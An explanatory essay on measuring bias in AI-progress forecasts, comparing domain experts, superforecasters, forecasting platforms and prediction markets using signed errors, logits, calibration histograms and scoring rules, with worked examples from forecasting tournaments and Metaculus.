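# Choosing less biased sources of AI forecasts instead of correcting biased ones

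## What it means for a forecasting source to underestimate AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, or when they will first be able to do it. Forecasters usually express them as probabilities. Someone who needs safeguards in place before an AI system can help a novice make a pathogen has to plan around such forecasts. If a forecast puts that capability too late, the safeguards will be unfinished when the capability arrives.

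In 2022, two groups of forecasters estimated when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students in which about 8% of contestants receive gold. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, as graded by the Olympiad's coordinators. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts) had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

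Both groups' forecasts were far too low on this question. One outcome does not show that either group generally underestimates AI progress, let alone that a reader should drop one group and listen to the other. Either conclusion would require a way to measure bias and many more outcomes.

### The sources and the two remedies

A source is the person, group, market or method that produces a forecast. Domain experts usually give their forecasts through surveys and panels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the weaknesses of surveys as framing effects (the answer changes with the wording), selection bias (the people who reply differ from those who don't) and anchoring (answers shift towards a number the respondent has already seen). Superforecasters earned the name on short-run questions about many subjects, which may or may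 not have prepared them to forecast AI. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, thousands of members post probabilities and the site combines them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. People who expect fast progress, including the heads of AI companies, are another source. Trend extrapolation needs hardly any judgement, because an analyst fits a curve to past measurements and continues it by a fixed rule.

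In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, which had also been too slow.

If that ranking is even roughly right, a reader can respond in two ways. The first is to rely only on the one or few sources with better records (selection), or keep them all and give the better ones more weight (reweighting). The second is to take a single pool, which combines several forecasts by a median or an average, and shift it by an estimate of how far off it has been in the past (correction).

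Selecting or reweighting sources can remove underestimation entirely only if some sources forecast too low and others too high, so that the outcome lies between them. This is called bracketing. Suppose four sources expect an AI system to score 40%, 45%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and the actual score is 70%. A weighted average of these forecasts can't exceed 60%, so no choice of weights would remove the underestimation. Selection and reweighting also work better if the sources go wrong for different reasons. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of forecasting methods, note that combined forecasts are more valuable when the methods are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated.

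Correcting forecasts, unlike choosing among them, can produce an estimate higher than any source gave. If the sources' combined forecast is 50%, adding 20 points gives 70%, even if no source went above 60%. But this works only if the sources still underestimate by as much as they did before. Forecasters read about their own mistakes, and if they have already raised their forecasts, adding the old error corrects for it twice.

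### Measuring the error with its sign

Signed error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a source expects the best AI system to score 60% on a benchmark by the end of the year and it scores 75%, the signed error is +15 percentage points. If it scores 50%, the signed error is −10 points. A positive error means the source underestimated progress on that question. A source has an underestimation bias when its signed errors average above zero over many questions.

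Percentage points are easy to read but treat all parts of the scale alike, which is misleading near the ends. A system that goes from 50% to 55% has got rid of a tenth of its mistakes, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has got rid of half. The logit takes account of this. For a score or a probability p it is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds. The step from 50% to 55% measures 0.20 logits and the step from 90% to 95% measures 0.75. A source that was five points too low on a nearly finished benchmark therefore missed by much more, on this scale, than one that was five points too low in the middle.

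We can't compute a signed error in logits for a yes/no question, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and the logit is infinite at both values. But we can still use logits to compare two forecasts of the same event. The 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts for the Olympiad differ by only 6.3 percentage points, but they differ by 1.4 logits, which means that the domain experts gave odds four times as high.

When the forecast is a date, the error is measured in months and the sign is reversed. Months early count as positive and months late as negative, because an early arrival means progress was faster than forecast. For example, Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) concerns the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Metaculus members' median forecast was 28 November 2025 and the question resolved on 3 February 2025, so the signed error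 was nearly +10 months.

Date questions can also make an unbiased source look as if it underestimates progress, because they resolve only once the event has happened. Suppose that in 2022 an unbiased source forecast 2028 for twenty events, of which half will come sooner and half later. An analyst who looks in 2026 finds only a handful of resolved questions, all of which resolved early, and would find the same for any source that gave those dates. The analyst can avoid this problem by checking what probability the source gave to each event happening by a fixed deadline, and counting the events that had not happened by then along with those that had.

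### Where the outcome falls in the forecast

A careful forecast is a whole distribution, with a range as well as a median. To use all of it, one can look up the percentile at which the outcome fell. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, writes this as

u = F(y),

where y is the outcome and F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than y. If a source put a 30% chance on a benchmark score of 62% or less, and the score came in at exactly 62%, then u is 0.30 and the outcome fell at the 30th percentile.

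Suppose a source's probabilities match how often events happen. Each forecast puts a 10% chance on the lowest tenth of its own distribution, so over many questions about a tenth of the outcomes should land there. The same holds for every other tenth, so the outcomes' percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. In symbols, P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and Y is the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) states the same idea in terms of ranks: if the forecast is calibrated, the real observation is indistinguishable from random draws from the forecast, so it is equally likely to take any rank among them.

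Outcomes spread evenly across a source's percentiles only if the source is unbiased and its ranges are the right width. When the spread is uneven, the shape of a histogram of u shows which condition fails. If a source underestimates benchmark scores, outcomes crowd into the high percentiles and the histogram rises toward the high end. If it underestimates progress when forecasting dates, outcomes crowd into the low percentiles, because events come sooner than most of the distribution allowed for. If a source is unbiased but overconfident, its ranges are too narrow and outcomes pile up at both ends.

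An error that looks large in months can also look less serious as a percentile. On the programming question, the members' median was almost ten months too late. But their forecast was wide, with its middle half running from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026, so the outcome was not very surprising. The event came about four weeks before that range began, which puts it below the 25th percentile. Even with a perfectly calibrated source, that happens on one question in four.

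### Telling bias from noise and from overconfidence

The three sources in the table below are invented. Each forecasts the best AI score on the same six benchmarks, giving a median and a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The percentiles are calculated by treating each forecast as a bell curve.

| Invented source | Signed errors on the six benchmarks (percentage points) | Average signed error | Average size of error | Stated 80% range | Percentiles of the outcomes |
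|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, biased | +9, +6, +11, +7, +8, +7 | +8 | 8.0 | median ± 12 | all between the 74th and the 88th |
| B, noisy | +14, −12, +9, −15, +11, −7 | 0 | 11.3 | median ± 18 | scattered from the 14th to the 84th |
| C, overconfident | +4, −5, +6, −3, +3, −5 | 0 | 4.3 | median ± 2 | all below the 3rd or above the 97th |

Source A's forecasts are always too low by nearly the same amount, so they are easy to correct. Adding 8 points to each one cuts the average error from 8 points to 1.3, which is lower than the error of either other source. This overstates the benefit, because the 8 points were calculated from the same outcomes used to measure the improvement. A better test would be to apply the correction to forecasts for the next six benchmarks. The most biased of the three sources may still be the most useful once corrected, which is the main argument for trying to correct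 a pool of sources before abandoning it.

Source B has larger errors than Source A but no bias, so shifting its forecasts in either direction would make them less accurate. Averaging them with forecasts from other sources would help if those sources' errors are independent of B's, because the errors would partly cancel. Source C has the most accurate medians before any correction, but its ranges are too narrow to be useful. A planner who used them to estimate the chance of an unusually fast year would get an answer close to zero every time. Source C's ranges need to be wider, and shifting its forecasts would not help.

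Real records are less tidy, and with few questions, noise is easily mistaken for bias. The usual check is to compare the average error with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number. Source B's errors have a standard deviation of about 12.8 points, so over six questions the standard error is 5.2. An unbiased source this noisy would quite often average +5 by chance, and a reader who took that for underestimation would be correcting a bias that doesn't exist. Source A's standard error is 0.7, so its average of +8 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce, provided that the six outcomes are independent.

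### How a good score can hide a bias

Most published track records report scores and leave out the signed error. The commonest is the Brier score, which for a yes/no question is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Metaculus, in an analysis of its own AI questions, supplies two points of reference: someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. The log score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and a forecast of 50% always costs 0.69.

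The Brier score and the log score treat small probabilities differently. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the domain experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, so the two groups look about equally bad. Their log scores are further apart, at 3.77 and 2.45. The Brier score can never exceed 1, while the log score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The log score is therefore the better measure when the concern is a dangerous capability that a source treats as nearly impossible, though a single extreme miss can then dominate the source's whole record.

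Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score a little algebra shows why, and also shows what the score leaves out. If an event has a true probability q and a source says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No source can avoid the first term, because the event is uncertain. The second is the penalty for being wrong, and it is smallest when p equals q. Because this penalty is a square, a source that says 20% when the true probability is 40% gets the same penalty as one that says 60%, so the score doesn't show the direction of the error. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022), a paper on forecasts of extreme weather, makes the general point that proper scores can be used to rank forecasters but cannot establish whether the outcomes are statistically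 consistent with the forecasts.

An average over many subjects hides even more. Suppose another source has a Brier score of 0.05 on each of 36 questions about quiet subjects and 0.80 on each of four AI questions. Its overall score is 0.125, half of what it would get by always forecasting 50%, so anyone choosing sources by overall score would gladly choose it despite its dreadful AI forecasts.

Something similar happened in the tournament that included the Olympiad question. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters and domain experts on 38 resolved questions and found their accuracy nearly identical. Yet both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.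 If a reader averaged signed errors across both subjects, counting faster progress as positive in each, the errors would cancel. A source's bias can differ by subject, so measuring its bias on AI requires AI questions. Even that category may be too broad, since Metaculus includes questions about funding, legislation and export bans under AI, and warns that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

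### When a comparison between sources is fair

Two sources can be compared only if they answered the same question, and small differences in wording can change the answer by years. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) resembles the tournament's question about the Mathematical Olympiad but requires the winner to be open source. Google's 2025 winner was not, so it did not settle the Metaculus question, and the platform's median of 12 June 2026 for an open-source winner can't show whether its members would have beaten the 2.3%. The rules for what counts as a win matter too. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI also reached gold level on the 2025 problems but never entered the contest and evaluated its own model, so only Google's result would have counted if a question had required official certification.

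Wording can even reverse the order of two forecasts from the same group. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's long-range AI questions together with the institute, gives the figures. Superforecasters put a probability of about 21% on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put only 13% on such an intelligence arriving by 2070, twenty years later, when the definition required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour. (The survey also carried no incentives, and more of them answered it, so wording is probably not the whole of the difference.)

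The forecasts must also date from the same time and use the same information. Participants in the tournament stopped updating on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so Hadshar compared the tournament's forecasts with Metaculus forecasts from 31 October. Another comparison in the same table is harder to interpret. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave general AI a 31% chance by 2030, against the superforecasters' 1%, but its forecast dates from 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its definition depended on an AI system passing a demanding conversational test. The sources, dates and definitions all contribute to the thirtyfold gap, and we can't tell from those figures how much each contributes. Trend extrapolation carries a different risk, because an analyst who fits a curve today to data ending in 2022 can honestly leave out all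 later data and still choose the type of curve now known to have predicted well.

The remaining condition is having enough outcomes and enough people behind each forecast. Only five domain experts answered the tournament's question about Bostrom and general AI, so their 9% forecast for 2030 could change a lot if one or two of them changed their minds. Metaculus members scored 0.207 on 64 yes/no questions about AI. Metaculus analysts then simulated random outcomes, assuming the members' probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. So if two sources' scores differ by a few hundredths over 64 questions, the difference may well be luck.

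That simulation treats the questions as independent, and questions about AI capabilities often aren't. Suppose a source makes forecasts for ten benchmarks and all ten outcomes land above its medians. For an unbiased source with ten independent outcomes, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which would be close to proof of bias. But one new model can raise the best score on mathematics, coding and reading tests in the same week. The source then made one mistake, about that model, and the ten benchmarks repeated it ten times. Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations. If n errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

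n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5 the result is 1.8. At 0.8 it is 1.2. A record with fewer benchmarks, spread over several years and several generations of models, can hold more evidence than a long list that a single release settled.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations of progress depended heavily on a few sources, that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale, and that testing procedures changed over time. If one organisation's tests overstate progress, every forecaster scored against them will seem to have underestimated it by similar amounts.

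Picking out one event that happened despite a 2.3% forecast doesn't prove that the source is biased. If a source correctly gives many different events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen. The AI systems also had some luck in this case. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the Olympiad usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025, and that the two winning AI systems solved the same five easier problems, for just enough points to take gold. They might have missed it with a more typical paper. This only partly defends the forecasters, though. Epoch AI was unimpressed because AI systems could already solve problems of this difficulty before the contest, in which case progress had exceeded the 2022 forecasts even earlier than the medal suggests.

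A single outcome is some evidence about which group to trust. The domain experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a reader who started with no preference between the two groups should now favour the experts on such questions by 3.7 to 1. Four independent outcomes with the same ratio would raise those odds to nearly 200 to 1, but four outcomes that all depended on the same model would leave them not far above 3.7 to 1.

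## Checking the record of domain experts and superforecasters

The Mathematical Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament allows an unusually fair comparison of domain experts with superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions in the same months under the same rules. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, including the Olympiad question and questions about three AI benchmarks.

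### How the tournament worked

To find experts, the institute wrote to organisations that study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), to university departments and to company laboratories, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the institute chose 80. Thirty-two of them specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The other 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters.

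According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts, participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Most participants spent dozens of hours on it.

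According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions, but this plan failed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither group materially changed the other's views. One participant later blamed this partly on fatigue, because the two groups met only after months of work and nobody had to post in the forum. The groups' forecasts therefore stayed far enough apart for a reader choosing between sources to compare them.

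### What each group expected of AI

The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH is a set of competition problems that need a written answer, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

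| Result that AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts' average of 24.6% should be compared with 50%, not 100%. If each figure is the chance that a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, an unbiased source's figures should average 50% over many questions, because progress should beat its median forecast about half of the time. The experts fell about 25 points short of that and the superforecasters about 40.

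Luck could account for some of the shortfall. An estimate of how much should leave out the Olympiad, because a question about a date resolves early only if the event comes early. On the other three benchmarks, the experts average 30% and the superforecasters 12%. If the outcomes were independent, an unbiased source would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12% or less about one time in 120. But better language models raised all three scores, so the outcomes were not independent. In the extreme case where the three benchmarks amount to a single outcome, the chances are 30% and 12%. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but only weak evidence that domain experts did.

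The experts' figures also come from few people. Only 32 AI specialists took part, and 51% of experts across all fields dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

### Equal accuracy on everything else

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between a median participant and one at the 57th percentile. The difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

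The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is more than five times the gap between the groups. On a question about an arbitrary subject, then, a reader gains much more by consulting many people than by choosing the right kind of person. A median helps less with AI progress, because most of these forecasters erred in the same direction.

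On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about the cost of clean hydrogen, and their forecast was further from the actual figure.

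On both climate questions and all four AI questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate than the superforecasters when the technology moved fast and less accurate when it moved slowly. Perhaps the AI experts didn't understand their subject any better than the climate experts understood theirs, and people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the experts' advantage on AI would last only as long as AI progress kept beating expectations, and they could become the worse source if it slowed down.

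### Why the experts came closer on AI

The experts did know some things that the superforecasters didn't. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run (the computation that produces a model) by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament closed, seems to have cost about $60 million to train, though that estimate is uncertain.

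But the experts still got the growth rate wrong, even though they knew the level. Their forecasts implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 5.7% to 19.5% a year, and the superforecasters' implied 6.4% to 11%. Epoch AI's estimate was 34% to 91%. The pattern was similar for improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI put the yearly improvement at a factor of 1.6 to 4.5, the experts at 1.4 to 1.7 and the superforecasters at 1.2 to 1.6. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the level. This may be why the experts were closer than the superforecasters but still too low.

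A later question reversed the two groups' roles because it was about forecasting, where superforecasters are the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters, and that one ranked above their median on questions taken from prediction markets. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal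 contest with hundreds of entrants, in September. Because the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them, the superforecasters' date may turn out to be only a year or so late. Still, they expected faster progress in their own field than the other groups did, as the AI experts had in theirs.

Superforecasters also rely heavily on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. They earn the title mainly on geopolitical questions, where the status quo usually lasts until the deadline, so forecasters who expect little change score well. The same approach worked on many of the tournament's 38 questions, and individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. But expecting little change led to poor forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which were changing quickly in 2022. A bias towards the status quo would explain the superforecasters'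 whole pattern of errors, including their smaller errors on climate technology.

Forecasters can make their base rates more accurate by revising them after a miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers revised their forecasts in a separate series of benchmark questions, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress in the series' second year.

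The tournament's experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had worked directly on existential risk for more than 200 hours, compared with 11% of superforecasters. People who already expected AI to become powerful had more reason to apply, and more reason to stay for months of debate that was unpaid unless they won a prize. The experts' lead may therefore not extend to AI specialists in general.

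A broader sample of researchers gives some support to that suspicion. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that in its December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved another. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take several years.

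If the proof holds, those researchers' median was about 28 years too late. That is a large error, but it comes from one question, and a median doesn't show how surprised the respondents should be. Someone whose median was 2054 might still have given 2026 a 10% chance. The survey is better evidence that publishing AI research doesn't by itself make people expect fast progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

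The institute's newer project asks the same people about AI every month, and a smaller share of its experts study existential risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which began in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute sought out prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

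Most of LEAP's superforecasters placed in the top 2% of participants in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Others earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. On many questions, panellists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so analysts can later tell whether an outcome that exceeded the median also fell outside the range. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

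In those surveys, experts and superforecasters disagreed less than you would expect from the tournament. On forecasts where one direction clearly means more progress, the two groups did not differ statistically significantly in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. For example, the median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

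With only 60 superforecasters, a real difference can easily miss statistical significance, so "69% agreement" probably overstates how alike the groups are. When the groups did differ clearly, superforecasters expected less progress about six times out of seven, the same direction as in the tournament.

The kind of expert made almost no difference to the forecasts. Analysts compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed statistically significant differences at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. Replacing the panel's economists with its computer scientists would give nearly the same forecasts, with nearly the same errors.

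### The panel's forecasts against events

Several of LEAP's forecasts can now be compared with events, although some of their deadlines are years away. The table combines the institute's figures with those that Todd, himself a panellist, published in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
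| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% (median expert), 50% (median member of the public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 (median expert), 2028 (median superforecaster) | Probably level in July 2026 |
| Share of US work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

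LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon afterwards. That already put the signed error for 2026 at +19 percentage points, or +1.1 logits. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher best score of 53% for the end of 2025.

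The set had only 15 problems, however, so a forecast of 14% meant about two problems. When LEAP asked the question, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a system with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least that many about one time in 20. The question also counts the best score by any system, which gives luck more chances to raise the result. The experts' forecast was very likely too low, but 19 points is not a precise measure of their bias.

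FrontierMath contains problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and its result is harder to attribute to a few lucky answers. The best score passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. The signed error is about +1.6 on the logit scale. Only 23% of experts gave a median of 90% or more for 2030. The panel also underestimated how long a task AI systems could complete by the end of 2026, since a model reached the forecast length in April.

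The question about work is different because the error may have come from the starting figure it gave. LEAP told panellists that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who started from 2% and forecast 4% expected use to double. If the true starting point was 4.1%, use actually grew by only about two-fifths. In that case, the panellists overestimated the growth of AI use but still forecast too low a level. Raising future forecasts by the 1.7-point error would be a mistake unless the next question also gave an outdated starting figure.

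Like any record of resolved date questions, this list leans towards underestimates, and the driverless-car and drug-revenue forecasts might still prove too optimistic. This bias is a smaller problem for the coding forecast because that forecast has a 2026 deadline.

### How much of the bias preferring experts removes

A reader who relied on the tournament's experts rather than its superforecasters would have given what happened an average probability of 24.6% instead of 9.7%. On the logit scale, this is half the distance from 9.7% to the 50% expected of an unbiased source. The gain is useful because planners will prepare more readily for an outcome they consider a one-in-four possibility than for one they consider a one-in-ten possibility.

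Relying on the experts would not have removed the whole bias, though. Neither group gave any of the four results a probability of 50% or more, so the two groups did not bracket any of them. The experts came close only on QuALITY, at 43.5%, and both groups' forecasts for ForecastBench now look too late.

The gain from switching from superforecasters to experts has probably shrunk since 2022, because the two groups agree more often in LEAP and the median expert's forecasts were still well below the actual results in coding and mathematics. Todd judges that superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most, which suggests that some gain remains. For a question about AI capabilities, experts are the better choice of the two, but their forecasts will still need an upward correction if the error persists.

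Individual panellists differ from one another much more than the groups do. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people, and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. On FrontierMath, the experts who forecast at least 90% for 2030 were much more accurate than the panel's median. The range of individual forecasts therefore included some results that the group medians missed. A reader could use the more accurate forecasters only by identifying them before the outcomes were known, and only if they stayed accurate on new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panellists who did best on questions like these and examine what they expect on other subjects.

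## Checking the record of forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets might automatically favor more accurate forecasters. A platform can give more weight to members with better records. A market gives more weight to people who stake more money, and people who keep winning have more to stake. If either mechanism works for AI forecasts, a reader can use the site's combined forecast without having to choose forecasters.

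### How a platform combines forecasts

In the years the analyses below cover, Metaculus combined its members' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to members who have forecast well in the past, then moves the result away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. One way to extremise is to multiply the logit by a number above 1. With a multiplier of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6%.

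Extremising helps when members are too cautious, for example because each has only part of the evidence, but it does harm when their forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. If members give a 10% chance to a capability that is about to arrive, moving the forecast to 3.6% makes the underestimate worse.

Because both methods use the same members and the same questions, Metaculus's record offers a small test of reweighting. On 64 yes/no questions about AI, the Brier score was 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.207 for the plain median, so weighting and extremising helped. On 88 AI questions with a numerical answer or a date, they did not. Metaculus scored those with the continuous ranked probability score,

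∫ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx,

where the question's range runs from 0 to 1, o is the outcome, F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to x, and the term 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome was no higher than x and 0 otherwise. This amounts to asking "will the value be at most x?" for every possible x and averaging the Brier scores. The plain median scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, where lower is better. In the discussion that followed, Metaculus's explanation was that members had been overconfident on the AI questions with the worst scores, and extremising had exaggerated the mistake.

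### How a market price forms

A typical contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event is 60% likely will buy at 45 cents, expecting to gain 15 cents on each contract, and purchases like this push the price up. How far they push it depends on how much each trader is willing to risk. In a standard model of cautious investors, who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a trader with wealth w and belief p who faces a price π buys

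w(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts. A negative number means that the trader bets against the event. Bets for and against must balance, so these amounts sum to zero across all traders, and solving for the price gives

π = Σwp / Σw.

The price is then the average belief weighted by wealth. Suppose nine traders have $100 each and think an event is 10% likely, while a tenth has $2,100 and thinks it is 60% likely. Their average belief is 15%, but the price is 45 cents. The price is a better forecast than the average if the rich trader earned that money by forecasting AI well, but it may be worse if the money came from betting on elections or from a salary.

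The price also depends on how much each trader bets. If every trader bets the same fixed sum on a contract that pays $1, the price settles where it equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. If traders' probability estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, the average estimate is 20%, but the price is about 29 cents. A reader who treats a price as the traders' average belief is therefore assuming something about how much each trader bet.

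When few people trade, a wrong price can also persist. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* covered the winning score in a contest built on a benchmark of visual puzzles. Its prices implied a combined 25.5% chance of a score of 50% or more. At the same time, a separate Manifold market on whether the top score would reach 50% stood at 16%. If the terms match as closely as the titles suggest, anyone could have profited by betting on a score of at least 50% in the second market and against it in the first. Apparently too few people thought the profit worth the effort. Trading in the first market totaled about 12,000 units of play money, 12 times what Manifold gives each new user.

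Long deadlines create another problem, because traders can't use their stake for anything else until the contract pays. Suppose everyone gives an event a 90% chance of happening within five years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in five years is worth 82 cents now, so a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens is worth 74 cents, and nobody will pay more. A bet against the event is worth 8 cents, so nobody will make one until the contract costs more than 92 cents. Between 74 and 92 cents, nobody has a reason to trade, so the price can stay anywhere in that range. By the same arithmetic, the price for an event that everyone considers 2% likely can stay as high as 19 cents. A long-dated contract on an AI capability could therefore make traders look far more worried than they are, unless the exchange pays interest on stakes.

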